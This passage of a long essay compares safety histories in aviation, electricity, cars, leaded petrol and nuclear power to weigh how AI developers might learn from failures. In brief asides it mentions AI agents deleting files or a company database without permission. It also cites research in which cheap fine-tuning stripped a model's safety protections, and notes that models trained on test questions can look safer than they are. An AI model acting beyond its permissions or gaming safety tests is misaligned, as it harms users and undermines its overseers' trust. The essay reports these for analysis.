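| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 11,400 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 5,300 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3,100 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1,500 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 510 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 290 |

The risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7 percent a year. This strongly supports premise 2 of the hopeful argument, that accident rates fell greatly. The rate also fell faster than traffic grew, so the falling rate does not hide a rise in total harm.

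IATA's more recent figures use a different measure, accidents per flight. They show one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one for every 3.5 million in 2012–16. Deaths were above average in 2025, when eight fatal accidents killed 394 people on board. Two accidents accounted for more than three-quarters of those deaths: the crash of an Air India airliner at Ahmedabad and a collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter near Washington. The number of fatal accidents varies too much for a single year to show a trend. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one in 2023 and seven in 2024.

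Neither set of figures covers all flying. Barnett's figures cover scheduled passenger flights, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement*. IATA leaves out executive jets, military and test flights, and aircraft weighing less than 5,700 kilograms, which excludes most private flying. Its total of people killed on board also excludes the 19 people who died on the ground at Ahmedabad and the three soldiers in the helicopter. Barnett includes deliberate attacks but counts Covid-19 deaths separately. He and Reig Torra estimate that infections caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths from March 2020 to December 2022, mostly among people who had not been on the flight. That is many times the number of passengers killed in crashes over those years.

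A worldwide average also hides large differences between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–22, a passenger in the worst group was 36.5 times as likely to die on a flight as one in the best.

### Regulation, jet engines, radar and simulators

Writers who cite aviation's safety record tend to credit one cause. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, credit regulation, specifically the founding of the FAA and the increasingly strict rules that followed. They report that an American or Canadian passenger in 1959 faced a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and that the odds in the United States and the European Union are now about 1 in 29 million, an improvement of more than a thousandfold.

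The dates make that hard to establish. Congress created the FAA in August 1958, and the Boeing 707 entered service two months later. Jet engines fail less often than piston engines, and jets fly above most bad weather. Radar coverage was spreading at the same time, so controllers relied less on pilots' reports to know where aircraft were. A single year at the start of the jet age is also a poor baseline, because crews were still learning to fly the new aircraft.

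Simulators also made flying safer, because pilots can now make mistakes in them and try again. Pilots used to practise emergencies in real aircraft, and some died doing so. In March 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew in New Orleans was practising a landing with two of the aircraft's four engines idling when it crashed into houses and a motel, killing all six people aboard and 13 on the ground.

The technology and the rules often depended on each other. Engineers had worked since the 1950s on devices to warn pilots of approaching aircraft, but Congress required airliners to carry them only after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Congress could require the devices because engineers had developed them. Airlines would probably have installed them more slowly without the law, since a device works fully only if the other aircraft also carries suitable equipment.

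The differences between countries are better evidence that equipment alone is not enough. Airlines across the world buy the same models from Boeing and Airbus, yet the risk to passengers differs by a factor of more than 30. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and government supervision must explain some of that difference, along with older aircraft and worse airports. IATA reports 0.98 accidents per million flights for airlines on its safety audit register and 2.55 for the others, but careful airlines may be more willing to join.

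Barnett suggests that the fall came from a mixture of better technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. Nobody seems to have convincingly measured how much each contributed. Premise 3 is that identifiable causes brought about the fall, and the aviation record supports a list of those causes but not a ranking.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

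Aviation had been learning from accidents for decades when two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing had given an old design larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

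Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Its pilot manuals did not explain MCAS.

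The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. This was an old arrangement. In 1955 the Comet inquiry considered and rejected having aircraft inspectors work for the Air Registration Board instead of the manufacturers. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report argues that the producer must be responsible for quality, and that a second set of inspectors would create its own dangers. Delegation also gives a regulator access to engineers who know the aircraft well, but it works only if the regulator learns about important changes. During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail, and key FAA officials did not know.

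On 28 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew realize they should switch off the motor that moved the tail, and they landed safely. Their report to the mechanics did not mention that they had switched off the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard.

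Investigators recovered the flight data recorder within days, and its data pointed to the sensor and the repeated nose-down commands. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive to remind pilots how to switch off the motor, but did not name MCAS. In December the FAA estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

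On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight leaving Addis Ababa. The pilots switched off the motor that adjusted the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel for adjusting it by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. Other countries grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

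The MAX had made perhaps half a million flights by then, so it had a fatal crash about once every 250,000 flights. That rate is more than 20 times the current average that IATA reports, but the average for all airlines still looked excellent. Indonesia and Ethiopia are both in Barnett's worst group of countries, so these deaths counted against that group even though an American company designed the aircraft and an American agency certified it.

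Regulators allowed the Comet to return before anyone knew the cause of the first crash. With the MAX, investigators found the main fault quickly, but the FAA relied on pilots to cope with it until a repair was ready. The repair seems to have worked. MCAS now compares both sensors and acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots train for the failure in simulators. In 2020 Congress also tightened the FAA's control over delegated work. Learning from accidents therefore still worked, but nobody with the power to ground the fleet acted on an accurate warning in time to save the people on the second aircraft.

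### Whether AI developers can learn this way

Learning from accidents has worked in aviation because airlines fly many similar aircraft, small failures are common, investigators can usually trace the cause, and a repair stays in place. Some of these conditions hold better for AI than for aircraft.

Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two Comet airliners, since they share every fault. A popular model can also accumulate more operating experience in a week than an airliner does in its working life. But customers give the model different instructions and connect it to different software, which can change how it behaves.

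Time is a bigger difficulty, because AI developers often replace their best model within months. Airlines still fly descendants of the 737, which first flew in 1967. The rule prompted by the Comet crashes came two and a half years after the first crash, and IATA notes that accident investigations routinely take more than a year. If AI investigations took as long, most customers would have stopped using a model by the time investigators explained its failure.

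AI systems often fail in small ways, though a wrong answer may go unnoticed if nobody checks it. How much these failures can teach us about large ones depends on whether they have the same causes. The United crew's near miss was useful because the TWA crew later made the same mistake. When a chatbot invents a court case, lawyers learn to check its citations, but the error is little help in predicting whether a later model could help someone make a weapon. Reports of AI incidents will be most useful where the minor and serious failures are of the same kind, as when one agent deletes a file without permission and another deletes a company's database.

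Tracing the cause of a failure is in some ways easier for AI than for aviation. A developer that has kept the records can rerun the same model a thousand times on the input that preceded the failure, changing one word at a time, which no investigator can do with a crashed aircraft. This shows what triggers the failure, but not why the model responds that way. MCAS did what its designers had specified, so investigators could compare the flight data with the design and find the mistake. Nobody writes down the rules a language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output is good enough, and researchers can connect only some of its behaviour to particular patterns in those numbers. A model's written account of its reasoning may also differ from how it produced the answer.

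The comparison with aviation is weakest when it comes to repairs. Retraining a model to correct one behaviour alters numbers that also affect others, whereas an engineer who strengthens a window frame does not normally change how the rudder works. Further training can also weaken the correction. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that training on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, removed much of the protection that OpenAI had built into GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the protection, though less. When the developer trains a new model, it has to establish again that the old fault is gone.

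Developers can still carry the tests forward. The 1956 rule on cabin testing outlasted the Comet 1 because it set out how to test any pressurised cabin. An AI developer could similarly turn every serious failure into a test that all its later models must pass, and a regulator could require competitors to use the same tests. Someone would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. A model trained on the questions may pass because that training makes it look safer than it is, just as de Havilland's test cabin passed because its treatment before the test made it look stronger than it was.

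## Electricity, cars and leaded petrol: known dangers left unfixed

People don't always fix a danger once they know about it. A New York state law of 1884 required electric companies to bury their wires by 1 November 1885, but four years later most wires were still overhead and people were dying from touching them. By contrast, the American aviation regulator can ground any aircraft whose owner misses a repair deadline. Engineers knew the wires were dangerous and how to reduce the danger. The same was true of cars in the 1950s and, in part, of leaded petrol in the 1920s.

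### Overhead wires in New York

Van Brunt, the presiding judge in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889), recounts that everyone soon recognised the companies could not meet the 1884 deadline. The legislature set up a commission to plan underground conduits and, in 1887, a Board of Electrical Control, which also issued permits for work on overhead wires. By October 1889 two of the three lighting companies in the case still had no adequate conduits to move their wires into. Western Union, the telegraph company, had challenged the law in federal court and lost in April 1889. The Circuit Court held in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York* that a state could impose such a rule even on a company that carried interstate and government messages.

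People in the electrical trade knew how bad the wires were. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, described them in a letter to the New York *Evening Post* in June 1888, after three deaths in a month. The usual wire was covered in painted cotton, which dried out within a few months and hardly insulated in the rain. It was called "underwriters' wire" because insurers had approved it, but electricians called it "undertaker's wire". Brown proposed watertight insulation with a minimum electrical resistance, and a device to stop the generator as soon as current leaked to the ground. Leakage breakers in modern homes work on a similar principle.

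On 11 October 1889 John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, died in a tangle of wires above a lunchtime crowd near City Hall. History News Network quotes the *New York Times* report that blue flames came from his mouth and nostrils. Two days earlier, the Board had resolved that the companies must stop using overhead lighting wires until its expert certified them. After Feeks's death the mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the city's workmen to take down the badly insulated wires.

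The companies obtained an injunction that made the city give them notice and time for repairs. They blamed the Board for refusing repair permits. In December the appeal court lifted the injunction. Van Brunt pointed out that the companies could have asked a court to compel the Board to issue permits, but had never tried. He found them guilty of gross negligence and held that any citizen could remove a wire that might kill a passer-by. The Board also deserves some blame, since it had not provided the conduits, and this divided responsibility let each side wait for the other.

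### Edison's campaign against alternating current

Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, which flows one way, at no more than 220 volts. Its main competitor, Westinghouse, sold alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and sent it through the streets at 1,000 volts or more. A higher voltage lets a supplier use less copper because it delivers the same power with less current. A wire with resistance *R* carrying a current *I* loses *I*²*R* as heat, so raising the voltage tenfold cuts the current to a tenth and the heat lost in the same wire to a hundredth. Transformers could lower the voltage again at the customer's house, but they worked only with alternating current.

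Feeks's death led the press to seek Edison's views. That day, Joseph Clarke of the New York *Morning Journal* wrote to Edison that the moment made his views "most opportune". Three days later Lloyd Bryce, editor of the *North American Review*, asked him for an article at once. In his reply, Edison repeated Bryce's warning that the public would probably have forgotten too much by the following issue.

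In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison opposed burying high-voltage wires because he thought the current would break through any insulation and enter houses through other wires in the same conduit. He wanted a legal limit on voltage, and cited limits on boiler pressure as a precedent. He would have allowed direct current up to 600 or 700 volts. He could not name a safe voltage for alternating current and wanted to prohibit it. These rules would not have affected his own company's system, but would have put Westinghouse out of business.

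Some of what Edison wrote was right. Insulation was poor, and alternating current at the frequencies used for lighting disturbs the heart more easily than direct current. But high-voltage direct current killed people too. In October, Brown sent Edison a list of 18 recent deaths, and clearly attributed only 10 of them to alternating current. Brown also counted 10 deaths from electric lighting in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888, and blamed alternating current for the rise. He did not say how many lamps or miles of wire the companies had added, so his count does not show whether the accident rate rose.

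Brown presented himself as a disinterested expert, but in February 1889 Frank Seymour Hastings of the Edison Electric Light Company sent him a list of Missouri officials who should receive a pamphlet. In March, Edison sent Brown a testimonial to help him persuade Scranton, Pennsylvania, to ban alternating current above 300 volts. New York State had also hired Brown to buy alternating-current generators for its first electric executions. Brown asked Edison to approve $5,000 for the generators and for a public contest against Westinghouse's equipment, with the money appearing to come from another company. He wrote that the plan would "head off investors". The New York *Sun* published letters from Brown's desk that August.

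Edison failed to stop alternating current. Brown told him in November that New York's Health Department had recommended a limit of 260 volts, but Westinghouse lit the Chicago World's Fair with alternating current in 1893, and by then the company that had absorbed Edison's was selling it too. As with the American drug laws, the deaths helped whoever already had a proposal, in this case a competitor. Edison's motive did not make him wrong about the danger. His proposal is better judged by the deaths it would have prevented, and at least six of the 18 deaths on Brown's list would still have happened under a ban on alternating current.

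### Insurers and a common wiring code

Insurers had a direct interest in preventing electrical fires because they paid for the damage. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published wiring rules in October 1881, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) identifies as the original ancestor of the American code. Other bodies wrote their own rules, and by the 1890s the country had more than five national standards, according to PASS.

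An earlier attempt to agree on one set of electrical rules had stalled. In 1890 insurers and electric companies founded a joint bureau, but its president never called a second meeting and the insurers revised the rules alone. The electric companies tried again at the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896. The minutes record their reason in a complaint by one of their leaders that they often had to throw out large stocks of material because the rules had changed. Insurers, architects, engineers, telegraph companies, General Electric and Westinghouse all sent delegates. More than 1,200 people in America and Europe received the draft rules, and in 1897 the insurers' national board adopted the final version in place of its own rules.

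A wiring code also needs someone to test the sockets and switches. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the testing company's authorised history, traces the company's origin to the Chicago fair, whose buildings of plaster and jute held miles of new wiring. Insurers considered refusing to cover the fair and brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston. His employers in Boston had turned down his idea of testing equipment before it went on sale, but in Chicago the insurers and some manufacturers backed him, and in 1894 he opened a laboratory above a fire station.

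Manufacturers paid for a test whether their product passed or failed, and in 1916 about half passed. From 1906, products that passed could carry a label, which also committed the maker to factory inspections. Demand grew from 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923. The arrangement worked because builders who wanted fire insurance had a reason to buy approved parts. It was less obviously suited to protecting people like Feeks, because fire insurers lost no money when he died.

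### Cars and the people inside them

By the 1950s researchers at Cornell University were studying what killed people in car crashes, partly with carmakers' money. Many victims died when they hit the steering column or the dashboard, or were thrown out through a door. Seat belts, padding and stronger door locks would have saved many of them. Ford advertised such features in 1956 but lost ground to Chevrolet that year, and many in the industry concluded that safety did not sell. In 1959 Volvo introduced Nils Bohlin's three-point belt, which crosses the chest and the lap, and let other manufacturers use the patent free. American carmakers mostly talked about bad drivers and bad roads instead.

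Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, attacked carmakers in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). In the first chapter he blamed the Chevrolet Corvair's rear suspension for crashes. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that summer without a vote against it. The company's conduct probably helped the law pass as much as the evidence about crashes did. Government tests in 1972 found early Corvairs no more likely to roll over than similar cars, so the accusation that drew attention, as with Edison, was not the strongest part of the case.

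US regulators required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but only about one American in seven was wearing a belt in the early 1980s. In 1984, 25 years after Volvo introduced the three-point belt, New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear seat belts. About nine in ten Americans now wear them.

The figures below come from federal statistics. The last row uses *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 law.

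| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,300 | 24.1 |
| 1950 | 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1966 | 50,900 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,600 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | 32,700 | 1.08 |
| 2025 | about 36,600 | 1.10 |

The death rate fell by about 3.3 percent a year from 1921 to 1966 and by 2.7 percent a year from 1966 to 2025, so the totals alone cannot show that the law worked. Better roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving also saved lives, and further gains may be harder once the rate is low. However, the rate had been rising in the early 1960s.

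Known safety measures can still be delayed. Potter (2026) reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that NHTSA has postponed its deadline for automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks by two years. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully in force. Crashes on American roads killed 16,750 people in the first half of 2026.

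### Do drivers cancel out safety devices?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the new standards had not reduced road deaths. He reasoned that people will drive faster in a safer car because speed is less dangerous to them. If a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 20 percent, drivers who have 25 percent more crashes of the same severity will die as often as before, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Pedestrians, who have no belts, are then worse off.

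Peltzman built a statistical model of death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He used it to predict how many people would have died from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. The actual total was about the same, but fewer people in cars and more pedestrians died than he had predicted.

Later studies mostly found that drivers offset only a small part of the benefit. Robert Crandall and John Graham concluded in 1984 that the protection from the devices far outweighed any change in driving. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's 2003 study of state seat belt laws found that belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had assumed, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. Drivers do offset the benefit in some cases. In a trial with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about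 as many accidents as cars without them. Drivers can feel that the brakes are better and brake later, but they don't notice a collapsible steering column unless they crash.

Peltzman's argument may apply to AI more strongly than to seat belts. A lawyer who finds that a chatbot is right 99 times in a row has good reason to stop checking its answers, and will then miss an error in the hundredth. Developers who measure only how often the model is wrong will overestimate how much safer its users have become.

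### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault in how fuel ignites that wastes power and damages the engine. He had already shown that ethanol worked too. The newsletter essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (Changing Lanes, 2024) argues that General Motors suppressed ethanol because the company could not patent it. Profit clearly mattered, but lead also had a practical advantage, since a few grams treated a gallon of petrol, while ethanol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel.

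Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and Midgley fell ill from it in 1923. In October 1924 lead exposure at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey killed five workers and put dozens in hospital. Some hallucinated and became violent. Workers at two other companies' plants also died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the producers suspended sales while the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, held a conference. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, argued that lead from exhausts would endanger the public.

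A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then had about seven months to study the question. It examined some 250 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel and saw no good reason for a ban. But it warned that harm might appear after longer use and asked for further research at public expense. The government did not fund it, and for about four decades most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose Cincinnati laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive.

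Kehoe held that lead was safe below a certain level in the blood, and that critics had to prove actual harm. He argued that some lead in the body was natural because he had found it even in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, but the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery. His standard of proof also favoured leaded petrol, because the people who might have proved harm had little money for research.

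The challenge came from outside medicine, from the geochemist Clair Patterson. He had measured lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the Earth, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the air kept contaminating his samples. He then found far more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, which suggested that the lead had arrived recently. In 1965 he estimated that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. He later used ice from Greenland to trace the increase over nearly 3,000 years. He lost research contracts, and in 1971 the National Research Council left him off its panel on lead in the air.

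New limits on smog, a separate pollution problem, finally pushed lead out of American petrol. To meet them, carmakers fitted catalytic converters from 1975, and lead ruins converters. The government also began limiting lead for health reasons, and won a lawsuit brought by the Ethyl Corporation, the main producer of the lead additive. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 percent, closely following the fall in leaded fuel. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, a century after Midgley's discovery, though many small aircraft still use it.

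### Why harm without an accident goes uncorrected

The deaths of 1924 led manufacturers to make their plants safer, and fewer workers died. The public no longer had deaths like these to react to, but exhaust still exposed millions of people to small doses of lead. No doctor could identify petrol as the cause of any one person's slow learning.

Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.6 points, a researcher would need to test about 520 exposed children and 520 similar unexposed children, and hardly any American children in the 1960s were unexposed.

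Courts also have trouble with this kind of harm. Suppose a product raises the number of people with some illness from 100 to 120. It caused 20 of the 120 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's illness is one in six. A claimant usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused their illness. Without other evidence, all 120 would lose, including the 20 whose illness the product caused.

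The safety institutions praised above could spread slow harm while preventing accidents. Merrill's first official test, in March 1894, was of asbestos paper, which he found fireproof but not a good electrical insulator. According to Underwriters Laboratories, its work and that of other fire-safety experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos prevented fires, but years later its fibres killed people who had worked with it. The laboratory tested for fire risks because that was what its insurers paid for.

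### Who has the evidence about AI

Some AI failures are as obvious as a falling wire, such as when a self-driving car hits someone or an agent deletes a company's records. Biased hiring software is closer to leaded petrol, because its victims may not know they have been harmed. Changing Lanes gives the example of an Amazon program that learned from ten years of applications to prefer men. Each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so the pattern is visible only to someone with all the records. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older applicants bring a collective claim that Workday's software had discriminated against them, which the company denies. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period.

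Harm to chatbot users is partly visible and partly dispersed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Like OpenAI's estimate for psychosis, the figure does not distinguish users the chatbot harmed from those it helped. OpenAI could make the estimate because it had access to the conversations. Patterson could measure lead in seawater without General Motors' permission, but outside researchers cannot read chatbot conversations unless the company or the users agree. They can still test a chatbot or survey its users.

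Lawsuits can make some of this evidence public. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. In a copyright case, a judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. But such orders come late and, because they cover what is relevant to the lawsuit, may leave out evidence that matters for public health.

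AI companies, like Edison, also have an interest in which rules follow an accident. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict state regulation. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Both sides are therefore spending money on AI, whereas the critics of leaded petrol had almost none to spend. Voters will hear much of the argument from companies that stand to gain or lose by the result.

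### Liability and insurance for AI

American courts have not settled when a developer is liable for its model's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself proceed with a claim that Character.AI's chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

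European law is clearer. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not discrimination or a lost job. The European Commission proposed a second directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in other AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

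Insurers are cautious about covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses in January 2026 that let them exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own exclusions. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use them.

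Insurers mainly fear that many customers will suffer the same loss together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 and will almost never see more than 130. If every customer uses the same model and one fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion. The expected cost is $100 million in both cases, but only a very large company could survive a $10 billion loss.

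Some insurers see a business in testing AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in July 2025, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them, much as boiler insurers combined inspection with cover. This approach could help with failures that are frequent and small enough to price. Insurers have less reason to look for harm that their policies exclude or that no victim can prove, which is how fire insurers came to approve asbestos.

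## Nuclear power: what a safety record can show about rare catastrophes

Insurers faced potential losses too large to cover long before AI. When American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations in 1957, private insurers would insure each one for no more than $60 million. WASH-740, a government report from that year, estimated that a bad accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). Congress let the industry go ahead by capping its liability at $560 million and having the government cover most of that.

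Steamboat builders had learned largely by trial and error, which is a terrible method when one failure can kill thousands of people. The 233 explosions that the Commissioner of Patents counted up to 1848 killed an average of about 11 people each. If reactor builders had needed 233 accidents to learn from, at 3,400 deaths each, those accidents would have killed nearly 800,000 people.

### Barriers and odds

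Nuclear engineers relied instead on defence in depth, which means putting several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, and a thick steel vessel holds the tubes. Emergency pumps cool the core if a pipe breaks, and a containment building around the reactor is supposed to hold whatever still escapes. For years engineers counted on that building to protect the public from even the worst accident.

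In 1966 reviewers realised that in the larger reactors then on order, a melted core might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled that engineers could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very unlikely, though nobody knew how unlikely. According to Wellock, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had commissioned two estimates but published neither. One put the chance of a major accident at no more than 1 in 500 per year of a reactor's operation, and the other put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion.

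### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a better figure. Nobody could count meltdowns, because no commercial reactor had had one. Rasmussen's team of about 60 experts built an estimate from the failures of parts, a method now called probabilistic risk assessment:

1. They chose a starting event, such as a broken pipe, and drew an event tree of what could happen next. The emergency pumps might start or not, and the containment might hold or not.
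2. For each system in that tree, they drew a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of valves, switches and human mistakes that could cause it.
3. They gave each part a failure rate, from operating data where they had any and from engineers' judgement where they didn't.
4. They combined these rates to get the chance of each sequence, added up the sequences that melted the core, and estimated how many people the radioactivity would harm.

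The hardest step is combining the rates. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a fire disables both, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was looking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of the backup systems at once, and the operators had to improvise a way to keep the core covered with water.

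The 1974 draft study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. Officials had expected 1 in a million. Wellock adds that the danger came mostly from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures, while regulators had focused on huge pipe breaks. The summary written for the public was much more comforting. It compared reactor accidents with other hazards, and people came to think a serious one was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city.

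The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but criticized the arithmetic. One example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred affected every rod, all three would fail 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good way to choose between these figures, so they took the geometric mean, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about 1 in 2 million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles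 the mind".

The Lewis committee could not tell whether the study's overall figure was too high or too low, only that its margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too small. The electricity industry's research institute replied in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study could have understated the risk by less than a factor of four and had more likely overstated it. In January 1979 the NRC sided with the committee. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable.

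### Three Mile Island

Five days later, Lewis appeared in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. John Taylor of the reactor maker Westinghouse pointed out that nuclear accidents at power plants had killed nobody in more than twenty years. The physicist Henry Kendall, a critic of the industry, answered that this was "no proof for the future". Lewis wanted an outside agency to study minor incidents at reactors, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aircraft.

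One such incident had already happened in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and they found the open valve in about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the plant, urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not sent them by March 1979.

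On 28 March the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at nearly full power. A light in the control room went out when the electrical signal holding the valve open stopped, so the operators believed the valve had closed. They too cut back the emergency water. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and people living nearby received, on average, less radiation than a chest X-ray gives.

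Rasmussen's team had named small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving these dangers too little priority. The accident therefore restored the method's standing, and according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, official inquiries called for more use of it. But the accident also cast doubt on Rasmussen's estimate that a reactor had a 1 in 17,000 chance of a meltdown each year. American power reactors had run for a combined 500 years or so by then. The estimate implied only about a 3 percent chance of a meltdown in that time, so either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low.

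Afterwards, the NRC required better control rooms, training and emergency plans. The companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they saw that one company's accident could ruin them all.

### Chernobyl

A warning failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island, and the same thing happened in the Soviet Union with a more dangerous type of reactor, the RBMK used at Chernobyl. In an RBMK, graphite sustains the nuclear reaction, while the cooling water absorbs some of the neutrons that drive it. If the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction speeds up and boils more water. Most Western reactors need water to sustain the reaction, so losing it slows the reaction down.

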